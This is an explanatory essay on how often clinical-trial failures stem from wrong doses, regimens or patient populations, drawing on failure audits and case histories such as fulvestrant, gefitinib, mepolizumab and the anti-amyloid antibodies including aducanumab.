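1. **Exposure.** Enough of the drug reaches the place in the body where it is supposed to act, and stays there for long enough. "Enough" means a concentration above the one at which the drug is potent, counting only free drug.
2. **Binding.** The drug attaches to its target there.
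3. **Functional effect.** Binding changes what the target does, for example by slowing an enzyme.

Each condition is a step in target engagement that depends on the one before it, and researchers can check each step separately. The first pillar may have been missing for BNC210, a Bionomics drug that failed to beat placebo in a Phase II trial for post-traumatic stress disorder. The review *Rodent models of post-traumatic stress disorder* attributes the failure to insufficient exposure.

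A higher dose will not always supply a missing pillar. The drug may be poorly absorbed or unable to enter the brain, or it may become toxic before it reaches the necessary concentration. Some of the unclear Pfizer programmes may have needed a new formulation or a different molecule.

We can still roughly estimate how many of these failures were false negatives by assuming that the untested mechanisms would have succeeded as often as the tested ones. If 13 programmes were unclear, 14 of the other 31 (45%) succeeded. Applying that rate to the 13 gives about 6 missed successes, or 20% of the 30 failures. If 19 programmes were unclear and all of them failed, 14 of the other 25 succeeded, and the estimate rises to about 11 missed successes, or 35% of the failures.

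These estimates are probably too high. Scientists who understand a target well are more likely to measure a drug's action on it and more likely to be right that it matters in the disease, so the tested mechanisms were probably better than the untested ones. The calculation also assumes that every untested drug had a tolerable dose that would have worked, and it uses only Phase II decisions made at one company more than fifteen years ago.

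Unclear tests do sometimes reach Phase III. *A Critique of the Drug Discovery and Phase 3 Clinical Programs* reviewed Alzheimer's drugs based on the theory that the protein amyloid drives the disease, and found that for most of them, the developers had not shown that the drug engaged its target. Those trials may therefore not have tested the amyloid theory properly. But Alzheimer's is an unusually difficult disease, so this finding may not hold for other fields.

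AstraZeneca did a similar review of its small-molecule projects from 2005 to 2010. It then adopted its 5R framework, under which teams look for the right target, tissue, safety, patients and commercial potential, according to Applied Clinical Trials. Dose is not one of the five, but it probably falls mainly under tissue and safety, since too low a dose leaves too little drug in the tissue and too high a dose causes harm.

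AstraZeneca's record seems to have improved afterwards. *Need for NAMs* (Filipova, Boomgaarden and colleagues, 2026), a review of published failure rates, gives a rate of 78.3% for 102 of the company's candidates from 2012 to 2016. Every other rate in its data for the 2000s and 2010s was between 87% and 95%. But AstraZeneca changed many things at once, including how it chose targets and patients, and there was no comparison group, so we can't tell from the improvement how many of the earlier failures were due to dose.

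### Doses that changed after approval

Researchers have also looked for dosing mistakes among drugs that succeeded. James Cross, Carl Peck and colleagues (2002) studied label changes for 354 drugs that the FDA approved between 1980 and 1999. Relias Media's *Studies find new drug dosages often too high* reports that the recommended dosage later changed for 21% of them, and that 70% of the changes were reductions made for safety. The Pharma Letter's *US educated consumers and Rx dosing changes*, which covers a conference talk by Cross and Peck, gives 22% and 80%.

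We would expect most changes to be reductions even if companies set doses too low as often as too high, so this pattern doesn't show that underdosing rarely causes failures. Suppose companies set the dose too low for 100 good drugs and too high for another 100. Many of the underdosed drugs would fail their trials and never get a label. Most of the overdosed drugs would work and win approval, and companies would lower the doses once enough patients had side effects. Someone who studied only the approved drugs would therefore find mostly reductions.

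Doctors are also more likely to notice a side effect than to notice that a benefit could have been larger, so label changes depend partly on who is paying attention. According to Relias Media, drugs from the late 1990s were more than three times as likely to need a dosage change as drugs from the early 1980s. Cross and Peck attributed the rise partly to better-informed patients who raised problems with their doctors.

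The rate also depends on how large a dosage change must be to count. Pink Sheet's *Dosage Changes Required for 8.3% of New Molecular Entities Following Approval* describes interim results from an earlier FDA study, which counted only changes of more than 33% and found them in 16 of 192 drugs approved in the 1980s.

### Reviews from 2022 to 2026

Recent reviews do not show how many late-stage failures were due to dose. Filipova and colleagues searched the literature for original data on why drugs fail in clinical trials and found 17 publications with 36 sets of figures, covering 1963 to 2016. On average, 77% of failures had "biological" reasons, a category that includes efficacy, safety and how the body handles the drug. The rest had commercial, strategic, undisclosed or unclassified reasons.

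Filipova and colleagues chose these categories to examine the limits of animal testing. Several of the researchers belong to organisations that promote or develop alternatives to it, but they registered their methods in advance, and the high share of biological failures is not surprising. However, they have no category for dose, so an underdosed drug and an inert one both count as biological failures. *Six decades of evidence* (2026), a reply to a critic, explains that the 77% summarises the reasons the original studies reported and does not identify the ultimate causes.

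*Drug repurposing* does list research design as a separate reason for abandoning drugs, but it counts articles instead of drugs. Of the 76 articles that discussed why companies abandon drugs, 59 mentioned lack of efficacy and 12 mentioned decisions about research design. These counts reflect how often people write about each reason, and a famous failure may appear in many articles.

### The range these audits support

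None of these audits isolates the share of Phase III failures that were due to dose. The FDA's *22 Case Studies Where Phase 2 and Phase 3 Trials Had Divergent Results* can't provide that figure either, because it is a collection of examples, not a sample of all failures.

| Audit | Sample | Result | Why it is not a rate for Phase III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sacks and colleagues | 151 drugs the FDA turned down on first review, 2000–2012 | Uncertain dose in 15.9% | Leaves out most drugs that failed in trials; includes doses that were too high |
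| Hwang and colleagues | 344 products that failed after entering pivotal trials, 1998–2008 | Lack of efficacy in 57% | Does not separate inert drugs from underdosed ones |
| Morgan and colleagues | 44 Pfizer programmes in Phase II, 2005–2009 | Unclear whether the mechanism was tested in 43% | Phase II only; uncertain denominator; an unclear test is not proof of a working drug |
| AstraZeneca | Its small-molecule projects, 2005–2010 | Led to the 5R framework | Dose is not a separate heading |
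| Cross and colleagues | 354 approved drugs, 1980–1999 | Dosage changed in 21%, mostly downwards | Contains no failed drugs |
| Filipova and colleagues | 36 sets of figures, 1963–2016 | Biological reasons in 77% | Has no category for dose |

Taken strictly, the audits show only that too low a dose could explain between almost none and 57% of the Phase III failures.

Combining two of the audits gives a more useful figure but requires some strong assumptions. Sacks and colleagues found efficacy deficiencies in 89 applications, of which 24 (27%) had an uncertain dose. If the same proportion held for the 57% of late-stage failures that Hwang and colleagues attribute to efficacy, dose would have been in doubt in about 15% of all late-stage failures. Some of those doses were too high, and some of the drugs would have failed at any dose. The FDA later approved at most 13 of the 24, so a better dose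 might have prevented 8% of late-stage failures or fewer.

The Pfizer figures suggest a higher share, between 20% and 35%, but those estimates depend on generous assumptions and concern an earlier phase, when companies know less about the dose. A reasonable guess is that a better dose would have rescued between 5% and 25% of the drugs that failed in Phase III. Nobody has measured this, and a good audit could easily find a number outside that range.

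## Drugs that failed and later worked with a different dose, regimen or population

The seven drugs in this section were all rescued, at least in part, meaning that they failed and later succeeded after somebody changed the conditions of the test. They are here because they succeeded, so they can't show how often a failed drug could be rescued. But they show what can be wrong with a first test, and whether anyone could have noticed at the time.

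They also failed in different ways. Zuranolone, gefitinib and mepolizumab each missed the primary endpoint of a large trial. Companies gave up on daptomycin and xanomeline because of side effects, though a drug that patients can't tolerate on one regimen may be tolerable on another. Pfizer withdrew gemtuzumab ozogamicin because it seemed toxic and ineffective. Fulvestrant was already on the market at a dose that worked, but not very well.

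### Changing the dose

**Fulvestrant** blocks the oestrogen receptor, which many breast cancers need in order to grow. Regulators first approved it at 250 milligrams a month, after two Phase III trials in which it worked about as well as anastrozole, an established hormone treatment. It then disappointed in a trial against tamoxifen, an older drug, in 587 women who had not yet received treatment for advanced cancer. Robertson, Abram and colleagues (2004), in *Comparison of fulvestrant versus tamoxifen for the treatment of advanced breast cancer*, report that the disease typically progressed after 6.8 months on fulvestrant and 8.3 months on tamoxifen. The difference could have been due to chance, but they could not rule out that fulvestrant was meaningfully worse. This was surprising, because fulvestrant had matched anastrozole, which had itself beaten tamoxifen.

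Fulvestrant, a monthly injection, was probably given at too low a dose at first. *Early phase clinical trials in oncology* (Jaki, Burdon and colleagues, 2023) uses it as an example of dose finding gone wrong. The Phase II trial had only 19 patients. Four started on 100 milligrams and moved up to 250 after a month, and the other 15 received 250 from the start, so the researchers could hardly compare doses.

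Developers already had some evidence that more of the drug might help. *Final Overall Survival* (Di Leo, Jerusalem and colleagues, 2013) cites studies of women about to have breast surgery, in which higher doses, up to the maximum tested of 250 milligrams, reduced the oestrogen receptor and a marker of cell growth more than lower doses did. If an effect is still growing at the highest dose tested, a higher dose would probably increase it further.

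In the CONFIRM trial, researchers gave fulvestrant to 736 women whose breast cancer had come back or progressed after earlier hormone treatment. The women received either the approved dose or 500 milligrams a month, and those on the higher dose had an extra injection on day 14 so that the drug would build up faster. The rate of progression or death was 20% lower on the higher dose, with no clear increase in side effects. Median survival was 26.4 months, against 22.3 on the lower dose. Di Leo and colleagues call this final survival analysis exploratory because they planned it after seeing earlier results. Regulators in Europe and the United States approved the new dose in 2010, six years after the trial comparing fulvestrant with tamoxifen was published.

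The higher dose did not shrink tumours in more of the women (9.1% on 500 milligrams, compared with 10.2% on 250). Early cancer trials often judge a drug by tumour shrinkage, and a small trial that compared the two doses this way would probably have found no reason to prefer the higher one.

The results of later trials are mostly consistent with CONFIRM. *Fulvestrant 500 mg vs 250 mg in postmenopausal women* describes a trial of 221 women in China where the median time to progression or death was 8.0 months on the higher dose and 4.0 on the lower. That trial was too small to establish a difference by itself. In FALCON, another Phase III trial, women on 500 milligrams went 16.6 months without progression, compared with 13.8 on anastrozole, according to the review *Emerging therapies for breast cancer*. Fulvestrant at 250 milligrams had been about equal to anastrozole, but the women in that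 comparison, unlike those in FALCON, had already had hormone treatment, so CONFIRM is better evidence that the dose mattered.

**Zuranolone** is a pill for depression that patients take for only 14 days. It strengthens the action of GABA, a chemical that dampens brain activity. Its developer, Sage Therapeutics (2017), reported strong results from a Phase II trial with 89 patients. Scores on the Hamilton scale, a standard measure of depression severity, fell by 17.6 points on the drug and 10.7 on placebo.

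The Phase III MOUNTAIN trial had much weaker results. *Zuranolone in Major Depressive Disorder* (Clayton, Lasser and colleagues, 2023) reports that by day 15 depression scores had fallen by 12.5 points among patients on 30 milligrams and by 11.1 among those on placebo (P = 0.116). Patients on 20 milligrams did no better than those on placebo at any point. The 30-milligram group had been significantly ahead of placebo on days 3, 8 and 12, but the designers had chosen day 15 for the primary endpoint.

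When Sage Therapeutics announced the failure, it pointed to patients who had no measurable drug in their blood and patients who were less ill than those in earlier trials. Of the 338 patients assigned to zuranolone, 30 had no measurable drug. Excluding them raised the advantage of 30 milligrams over placebo from 1.4 to 1.8 points. Among patients with a starting score of at least 24, the advantage was 2.3 points. Both results were nominally significant.

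These results are weaker than they look. Clayton and colleagues chose the groups after the trial and did not correct for multiple comparisons. Blood tests can identify patients who skipped the drug but not those who skipped the placebo. If researchers remove only those who skipped the drug, they may be comparing relatively conscientious patients on zuranolone with a mix of more and less conscientious patients on placebo.

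For the next trial, WATERFALL, Sage raised the dose to 50 milligrams and enrolled only patients with severe depression. *Zuranolone for the Treatment of Adults With Major Depressive Disorder* (2023) reports that scores fell by 14.1 points on the drug and 12.3 on placebo, a statistically significant difference. Sage announced this result in June 2021, about 18 months after announcing that MOUNTAIN had failed.

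The advantage over placebo was only 0.4 points larger in WATERFALL than in MOUNTAIN, so the trials don't establish that 30 milligrams was too little. WATERFALL's advantage was also smaller than the 2.3 points among MOUNTAIN's more severely depressed patients, who took the lower dose. WATERFALL had about 267 patients in each group, compared with about 160 in the main analysis of MOUNTAIN. If scores varied as much in both trials, a difference of 1.4 points would have been just significant in a trial of WATERFALL's size (P of about 0.04). The extra patients may therefore have contributed as much to WATERFALL's significant result as the extra 20 milligrams.

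In August 2023 the FDA approved zuranolone for postpartum depression but declined to approve it for major depression, saying that Sage would need at least one more trial. In separate postpartum trials, 30 milligrams and 50 milligrams had each beaten placebo by about four points. In major depression, zuranolone met its endpoint on the second attempt after missing it on the first, but it did not win approval, and it is a rather poor example of a drug rescued by a higher dose.

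**Gemtuzumab ozogamicin**, an antibody that carries a poison into leukaemia cells by attaching to the surface protein CD33, needed smaller doses. In 2000, the FDA gave it accelerated approval, which rests on early evidence and requires later confirmation, for older patients whose acute myeloid leukaemia had returned. They received two doses of 9 milligrams per square metre of body surface, two weeks apart.

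The confirmatory trial, S0106, added a single dose of 6 milligrams per square metre to chemotherapy for newly diagnosed adults aged 60 or younger. Patients given the drug did not live longer than those on chemotherapy alone. The FDA reported that 5.7% of patients given the drug died from toxicity during the first round of treatment, compared with 1.4% of the other group. Pfizer withdrew the drug in 2010.

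Researchers in France had already been working on a different schedule. Leukaemia cells take in the antibody along with the CD33 it has attached to, then put fresh CD33 on their surface within days. Several small doses might therefore deliver a lot of poison to the cells while avoiding the high peaks that seemed to damage the liver. In the ALFA-0701 trial, which began in 2008, the researchers gave patients aged 50 to 70 chemotherapy with or without the antibody, dosed at 3 milligrams per square metre on each of days 1, 4 and 7.

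In the FDA's analysis, patients on the drug went a median of 17.3 months before treatment failed, the leukaemia returned or they died, compared with 9.5 months on chemotherapy alone. Median survival was also longer (27.5 months versus 21.8), but the difference was not statistically significant. The FDA approved the drug again in September 2017, seven years after its withdrawal, and kept a prominent warning about liver damage.

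The two trials differed in more than the schedule. In S0106, patients on gemtuzumab ozogamicin received less of one of the chemotherapy drugs than the comparison group, which may have hidden some benefit. S0106 showed that the regimen was dangerous, but it did not compare schedules, so it could not show how to make the regimen safer. The clue to a safer schedule came mainly from laboratory work on CD33. If the French researchers had not started before Pfizer withdrew the drug, it might well have stayed off the market.

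### Changing the regimen

**Daptomycin** is an antibiotic that Eli Lilly developed in the 1980s. When volunteers took 4 milligrams per kilogram every 12 hours, some had muscle pain and weakness, and their blood contained high levels of an enzyme that leaks from damaged muscle. The drug killed bacteria well, but Lilly doubted that patients could safely take enough of it to treat serious infections, and stopped development in the early 1990s.

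Cubist Pharmaceuticals licensed daptomycin in 1997 and investigated whether the muscle damage it caused depended on the size of each dose or the time between doses. Its scientists gave dogs the same daily total, either as 25 milligrams per kilogram every eight hours or as 75 milligrams per kilogram once a day. The dogs dosed once a day had much higher peak levels of the drug in their blood but less muscle damage. The scientists suggested that muscle could repair itself during the longer gap.

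Cubist therefore gave patients the drug once a day. In its Phase III trials for complicated skin infections, treatment with 4 milligrams per kilogram succeeded in about 83% of the patients who could be assessed, compared with 84% on standard antibiotics. The muscle enzyme rose in 2.8% of patients on daptomycin and 1.8% of the others. FDA approved the drug in 2003, about 12 years after Lilly stopped.

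These patients also took half as much each day as Lilly's volunteers had, so the trials alone don't show whether the schedule or the lower daily dose made the drug safe. The dog experiment does separate the two explanations, because it compared schedules at the same total dose. Lilly's human data showed the muscle damage but, without that comparison, couldn't show that a different schedule would help.

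Cubist also tested daptomycin against pneumonia, where it did worse than a standard antibiotic. Surfactant, the substance that coats the inside of the lungs, inactivates the drug, so a better dosing schedule could not fix the problem.

**Xanomeline**, another Lilly drug, activates muscarinic receptors, which help regulate thinking and perception in the brain but also act on the gut, sweat glands and other organs. In a six-month trial published in 1997, 343 people with Alzheimer's disease took placebo or one of three doses. The highest dose, 225 milligrams a day, seemed to improve thinking somewhat, but 52% of the patients taking it quit because of side effects. Many had nausea or vomiting, and some fainted.

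In the trial, patients on xanomeline had fewer hallucinations and delusions, and the improvement grew with the dose. Lilly later supported a trial in 20 people with schizophrenia, which also had encouraging results. But the side effects came from the same action on muscarinic receptors as the benefit, so a lower dose would probably have reduced both.

Karuna Therapeutics separated xanomeline's effects in the brain from its effects in the rest of the body by adding a second drug, trospium. Trospium blocks muscarinic receptors but barely enters the brain, so it counteracts xanomeline mostly outside the brain. In healthy volunteers, the combination caused the typical side effects in about half as many people as xanomeline alone.

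In the Phase III EMERGENT-2 trial, 252 adults with schizophrenia took the combination or placebo for five weeks. Scores on a standard symptom scale fell by 21.2 points on the combination and 11.6 on placebo. Patients could take up to 250 milligrams of xanomeline a day, more than the dose that had made half of the Alzheimer's patients quit, yet only 7% stopped because of side effects, compared with 6% on placebo. The schizophrenia patients were much younger than the Alzheimer's patients and their trial was much shorter, which probably explains part of the lower dropout rate. The FDA approved the combination in September 2024, 27 years after the Alzheimer's trial was published.

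Xanomeline's later success involved a different disease as well as a different regimen, so it does not show that the drug would have worked in Alzheimer's disease if Lilly had added trospium.

### Changing the population

**Gefitinib** blocks EGFR, a receptor that tells cells to grow. In the ISEL trial, published in 2005, researchers gave the drug or a placebo to 1,692 people with advanced lung cancer that chemotherapy had failed to control. Median survival was 5.6 months on gefitinib and 5.1 months on placebo, which was not a statistically significant difference. The FDA, which had approved the drug in 2003 because it shrank some tumours, then limited it mostly to patients who were already benefiting.

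By then, researchers had a good idea of what was wrong. In 2004, two groups had found that the tumours that shrank dramatically on gefitinib usually had mutations in the EGFR gene. These mutations are more common in people who have never smoked and in people of East Asian origin. In ISEL, median survival among never-smokers was 8.9 months on gefitinib and 6.1 months on placebo. Among patients of Asian origin, it was 9.5 months on gefitinib and 5.5 months on placebo. The trial's investigators had planned both comparisons in advance.

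A trial can easily miss a benefit that only a few patients get. If one patient in ten can respond, and the others neither gain nor lose, the average benefit is a tenth of what the responders get. To detect it with the same power, a trial would need about a hundred times as many people as one in which every patient could respond. *Beyond the P Value* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2026) lists gefitinib's early failure as an example of a mismatch between a drug and the population in its trial.

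The next large trial, IPASS, enrolled 1,217 people in East Asia who had smoked little or never. All had adenocarcinoma, the type of lung cancer in which EGFR mutations are most common, and took either gefitinib or standard chemotherapy as their first treatment. The researchers did not require a mutation for entry, but they could test the tumours of 437 patients and found one in about 60% of them.

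The rate of progression or death was 52% lower on gefitinib than on chemotherapy among patients with a mutation, but nearly three times as high among those without one. Enrolling more people like those in ISEL would therefore have been a poor solution, because even if the average benefit had become significant, doctors would still have been giving the drug to many people who needed something else.

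IPASS appeared in 2009, four years after ISEL. European regulators approved gefitinib for patients with EGFR mutations the same year, and the FDA did so in 2015. Both trials used 250 milligrams a day, so dose can't explain the reversal. The comparison drug and the stage of treatment did change, but the difference in results between IPASS patients with and without mutations makes the choice of patients by far the best explanation.

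**Mepolizumab** is an antibody against interleukin-5, a protein that helps eosinophils, a type of white blood cell, survive. Eosinophils often build up in the airways of people with asthma. In a trial published in 2007, 362 people whose asthma persisted despite inhaled steroids received either a placebo or mepolizumab at 250 or 750 milligrams. The drug lowered eosinophil counts in their blood and sputum but did not improve the primary endpoint, how fast they could breathe out.

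Patients could not breathe noticeably better, even though the drug had reached its target and removed many of the cells thought to cause the disease. This looked like convincing evidence against the whole idea, but the researchers had not selected patients with many eosinophils. They had also measured everyday lung function, while eosinophils may matter more for severe attacks. Patients on the higher dose did have fewer attacks, although the difference narrowly missed significance.

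Later trials enrolled people with repeated attacks and signs of high eosinophils, and counted their attacks. The DREAM trial, published in 2012, enrolled 621 such patients. They averaged about 2.4 attacks a year on placebo and 1.2 on 75 milligrams of mepolizumab. A dose ten times higher did hardly any better. The doses in the 2007 trial had therefore been ample, and raising them would have been the wrong response to its failure. The FDA approved the drug for severe eosinophilic asthma in November 2015, eight years after the first trial's results were published.

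The new endpoint may have mattered as much as the new patients. In DREAM, mepolizumab halved the number of attacks but had little effect on lung function. A trial with the right patients could have failed again if its endpoint had still been lung function, and the company might reasonably have given up. A later trial found a modest improvement in lung function.

### What the clues were worth

The table shows where the best clue came from in each case. "Years" is the time from the first trial's published result to approval. For daptomycin and gemtuzumab ozogamicin, it starts instead when the company stopped development or withdrew the drug.

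| Drug | First failure | Main change | Where the clue was | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fulvestrant | Weak result at an approved dose | Higher dose, plus an early extra injection | Earlier studies, where the effect was still rising at the highest dose | 6 |
| Zuranolone | Missed endpoint | Higher dose, sicker patients, larger groups | First trial, in groups chosen afterwards | Not approved for major depression |
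| Gemtuzumab ozogamicin | Toxicity and no survival benefit | Smaller, divided doses | Laboratory work on CD33 | 7 |
| Daptomycin | Muscle toxicity | Once-daily dosing | Later experiments in dogs | About 12 |
| Xanomeline | Side effects outside the brain | Added trospium and changed the disease | First trial, in patients' psychotic symptoms | 27 |
| Gefitinib | Missed endpoint | Patients likely to have EGFR mutations | First trial's planned subgroups, and tumour genetics | 4 in Europe, 10 in the US |
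| Mepolizumab | Missed endpoint | Patients with high eosinophils, and a new endpoint | First trial, in the number of attacks | 8 |

Four of the first trials contained a useful clue that would have been hard to tell from a chance result at the time. Li and colleagues warn doctors to be extremely cautious about evidence from subgroups alone, and suggest using it to plan another trial. Gefitinib had the strongest clue because the genetic findings came from different patients and explained why the subgroups in ISEL should differ. Zuranolone's was much weaker because its developer looked for an explanation after the trial failed.

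Fulvestrant's second test best isolates the effect of dose. CONFIRM randomly assigned similar women to the old or new dose, so its result is hard to attribute to different patients or a more sensitive endpoint. Most of the other developers changed several things at once, because they wanted a drug that worked and had little reason to pay to repeat the failed conditions. This makes success more likely but leaves it less clear why the first trial failed.

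Many plausible explanations for a drug's failure are never tested. *Drug repurposing* describes nelivaptan, which seemed ineffective against depression and anxiety. The receptor it blocks is active mainly during acute stress, but the patients in its trials had chronic stress, so it may have been tested in the wrong people. A company contact suggested that the drug was no longer available, which makes it hard for anyone else to find out whether it would work in a different population, as gefitinib did.

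## Drugs that failed again, and how "wrong dose" becomes an excuse

Companies sometimes retest a failed drug at a higher dose, and it fails again. This happened repeatedly with antibodies against beta amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. Developers hoped that removing it would slow the disease. *The “rights” of precision drug development for Alzheimer’s disease* (Cummings, Feldman and Scheltens, 2019) names solanezumab, gantenerumab and crenezumab among the antibodies whose developers raised the dose several-fold after earlier trials had shown no benefit.

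Cummings and colleagues trace part of the difficulty to Phase I. If researchers never find the highest dose that people can tolerate, nobody can rule out after a later failure that a higher dose would have worked. That limit is hard to find for antibodies, so developers often settle for whatever dose is practical. The chance that a higher dose would work can be a good reason for a second trial, but people can make the same argument after the second trial fails.

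### Three antibodies at higher doses

Eli Lilly first tested solanezumab at 400 milligrams every four weeks in two Phase III trials, each with about 1,000 people who had mild or moderate Alzheimer's disease. The first trial missed both of its primary endpoints, but patients with mild disease did better on a test of thinking if they were on the drug. Before the second trial ended, Lilly changed its primary endpoint to a version of that test in mild patients only. Solanezumab missed that endpoint too, according to *A Critique of the Drug Discovery and Phase 3 Clinical Programs*, although the pooled results of the two trials showed a significant benefit.

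Lilly then ran a third trial, in 2,129 people with mild disease and confirmed amyloid. *New treatments in Alzheimer's disease* reports that scores on the thinking test worsened by 6.65 points on the drug and 7.44 on placebo (P = 0.10). The dose was still 400 milligrams, which lowered the concentration of free, dissolved amyloid by about 90%. Since solanezumab binds dissolved amyloid, a higher dose could have lowered that concentration only a little further.

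Researchers tried one anyway, giving people who had amyloid in their brains but no symptoms yet up to 1,600 milligrams every four weeks for 240 weeks. *Amyloid antibody therapy for early-stage Alzheimer's disease* reports that the treated participants declined slightly more than people on placebo, a difference that could easily be chance (P = 0.26). Amyloid in their brains still increased, by 11.6 units on a standard scale, compared with 19.3 on placebo.

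Roche's gantenerumab binds clumped amyloid. In its first Phase III trial, 797 people with early symptoms received 105 milligrams, 225 milligrams or placebo every four weeks. The primary endpoint was the CDR-SB, a scale of thinking and daily life that runs from 0 to 18, with higher scores being worse. Roche stopped the trial for futility. *A phase III randomized trial of gantenerumab in prodromal Alzheimer’s disease* reports that scores had worsened by 1.60 points on placebo, 1.69 on the lower dose and 1.73 on the higher one.

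Roche then raised the dose to the equivalent of 1,020 milligrams every four weeks, more than four times the earlier maximum. *Gantenerumab*, a review written before the results came out, describes how doctors increased the dose over nine months to limit brain swelling, a common side effect of these antibodies, and how the trials ran for 27 months to leave time for a benefit to appear. The two new trials had 1,965 participants in total. Patients on the drug declined by 0.31 and 0.19 points less than those on placebo, but neither difference was significant. Roche said that the drug had removed less amyloid than expected, so someone could still argue that even this dose was too low.

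Genentech's crenezumab missed its endpoints in Phase II at 300 milligrams under the skin or 15 milligrams per kilogram into a vein. Patients with mild disease seemed to decline a little more slowly in two trials, though not significantly. The researchers suggested in *Amyloid positron emission tomography and cerebrospinal fluid results from a crenezumab anti-amyloid-beta* that treating people earlier and with more of the drug might help. Genentech followed the suggestion in Phase III, giving 60 milligrams per kilogram, four times the earlier intravenous dose, but stopped for futility. *Monoclonal antibodies and small molecules*, a 2026 review, reports no subgroup that clearly benefited.

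### Lecanemab

Lecanemab, an antibody of the same class from Eisai and Biogen, met its endpoint. *Monoclonal Antibody Treatments for Alzheimer's Disease* reports that over 18 months CDR-SB scores worsened by 1.21 points on the drug and 1.66 on placebo. The 95% confidence interval for the difference was 0.23 to 0.67 points, so chance is unlikely to explain it, but the benefit is small on an 18-point scale.

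Lecanemab's success makes it more plausible that removing amyloid can slow the disease. It is much weaker evidence that the other antibodies were underdosed, because they bind different forms of amyloid. Solanezumab binds single amyloid molecules, while lecanemab mainly binds clumps and clears plaques. Raising solanezumab's dose above 400 milligrams would not have made it work like lecanemab, so a patient who needed plaques cleared needed a different drug.

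Gantenerumab is a closer comparison because it also clears plaques. When researchers combined its two higher-dose trials, they estimated that it slowed decline by 9%, compared with 27% for lecanemab. Gantenerumab may have a weak effect that each trial was too small to establish. But Roche had already raised the dose more than fourfold, and we have no evidence that patients could tolerate a dose high enough to match lecanemab's effect.

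Eisai had also done more dose finding. Its Phase II trial compared five doses of lecanemab (then called BAN2401), and Cummings and colleagues cite it as an example of how to choose a dose for Phase III.

### Aducanumab

In 2015 Biogen took another antibody, aducanumab, from a Phase Ib trial straight into two identical Phase III trials, EMERGE and ENGAGE, so it was still learning about the dose while it ran the confirming trials. Each trial compared a low dose and a high dose with placebo in about 1,640 people with early Alzheimer's disease. About two thirds of the participants carried ApoE ε4, a gene variant that raises the risk of Alzheimer's disease and of brain swelling on the drug. In the high-dose group, carriers initially had a target of 6 milligrams per kilogram, and non-carriers had a target of 10. Biogen raised the carriers' target to 10 in March 2017, but the trial sites took about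 18 months to implement the change.

The designers had decided in advance to count both trials as futile if the conditional power was below 20% for every dose in both. Conditional power is the probability, given the results so far, that the final result will be significant. Calculating it requires an assumption about the results still to come. Budd Haeberlein, Aisen and colleagues (2022) based this assumption on pooled data from EMERGE and ENGAGE because they expected the drug to have a similar effect in both, as they explain in *Two Randomized Phase 3 Studies of Aducanumab in Early Alzheimer’s Disease*.

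An invented example shows how much this assumption can matter. Two trials are half finished, and each needs a final benefit of 1.96 standard errors to be significant. Trial A shows a benefit of 1.4 standard errors, and Trial B shows harm of 1.2. If the second half of Trial A resembles its first half, it has a 51% chance of success. If the second half resembles the average of both trials so far, the chance falls to 10%, and Trial A counts as futile under the rule.

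Something similar happened to EMERGE. At the interim analysis, high-dose patients had declined 18% less than placebo patients in EMERGE but 15% more in ENGAGE. The forecast based on pooled data from both trials fell below the threshold, so Biogen stopped them on 21 March 2019. Budd Haeberlein and colleagues recalculated the conditional power of the high dose from each trial's own data and got 59% for EMERGE and 0% for ENGAGE. Under that method, the trials would have continued.

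The interim analysis had covered roughly the first half of the patients to enrol. By the time Biogen stopped the trials, researchers had collected 65.2% more observations. In October 2019, Biogen announced that EMERGE had met its primary endpoint in this larger dataset. Patients on the high dose had worsened by 0.39 points (22%) less than those on placebo (P = 0.012). In ENGAGE, patients on the high dose had worsened by 0.03 points more than those on placebo (P = 0.83).

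These results are less contradictory than they look. Judging from their confidence intervals, if the drug had the same true effect in both trials, the results would differ by this much about one time in twenty. A weighted average of the two gives a benefit of about 0.18 points with a P value of about 0.10, which is consistent with a small real effect or none.

Biogen argued that patients in ENGAGE had received too little of the drug. ENGAGE enrolled faster, so more of its patients joined before the target dose went up. Mallinckrodt, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Partially Discordant Results in Phase 3 Studies of Aducanumab*, excluded the first 800 people to enrol in each trial. Among the rest, the high dose slowed decline by 29% in ENGAGE and 24% in EMERGE.

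However, nine people in ENGAGE's high-dose group declined extremely fast, and eight of them were among the first 800. Mallinckrodt and colleagues calculate that one such patient cancels the average benefit of about 20 others. Excluding the early patients removed most of these outliers along with most of the low doses, and nobody can cleanly separate the two effects. Mallinckrodt and colleagues say their analysis is a partial explanation and does not replace the planned result.

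The dose explanation has another weakness. *Evaluation of cognitive, functional, and behavioral effects observed in EMERGE* reports that the high-dose group's cumulative exposure was only about 8% lower in ENGAGE than in EMERGE, at 109.1 milligrams per kilogram compared with 118.3. The low-dose groups in both trials received less than that and still did slightly better than placebo. Mallinckrodt and colleagues acknowledge that if dose alone explained the results, ENGAGE's high-dose group should have fallen between the low-dose groups and EMERGE's high-dose group. Instead, it did worse than all of them.

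FDA's reviewers disagreed openly when its advisers met in November 2020. The clinical review called EMERGE's results exceptionally persuasive on several measures. The agency's statistician, Tristan Massie, saw "no compelling, substantial evidence" that the drug slowed the disease and asked for another study (RAPS's *adcomm gives big thumbs down to aducanumab*). The advisers refused to consider EMERGE apart from ENGAGE. Ten voted against accepting EMERGE as the primary evidence that the drug worked, and one was uncertain (Alzheimer Europe's *FDA Advisory Committee does not recommend approval of Aducanumab*). But five voted that Biogen had shown the drug's biological action, while none voted against and six were uncertain.

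The FDA granted accelerated approval in June 2021 because aducanumab removed plaques, and the agency considered plaque removal reasonably likely to predict a benefit. Three advisers resigned in protest, and European regulators refused the drug that December (*Conventional Versus New Treatment*). In January 2024, Biogen announced that it would stop selling aducanumab and end ENVISION, the confirmatory trial the FDA had required. The company said it wanted to put the money into other Alzheimer's treatments and that the decision had nothing to do with safety or efficacy.

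The forecast that led to the 2019 stop was wrong about EMERGE, but not necessarily about the drug. ENGAGE would probably have failed anyway, and the 59% figure comes from a method chosen after the trials had diverged. It is safer to conclude that a futility analysis is unreliable if the dose has changed partway through, because the first patients to finish are also the ones who received the least of the drug. Mallinckrodt and colleagues recommend using the latest data possible, and even delaying a trial until an important design question is settled. They think Biogen should not have stopped these trials. Whether aducanumab slows Alzheimer's disease remains disputed, and ENVISION was the study most likely to settle the question.

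### Promising drugs that Phase III did not confirm

The FDA's *22 Case Studies Where Phase 2 and Phase 3 Trials Had Divergent Results* (2017) describes drugs, vaccines and devices that had promising Phase II results. Phase III trials then failed to confirm efficacy in 14 cases, safety in one, and both in seven. That left 21 of the 22 without convincing evidence of benefit, and for most of them nobody has shown that a better dose would have changed this.

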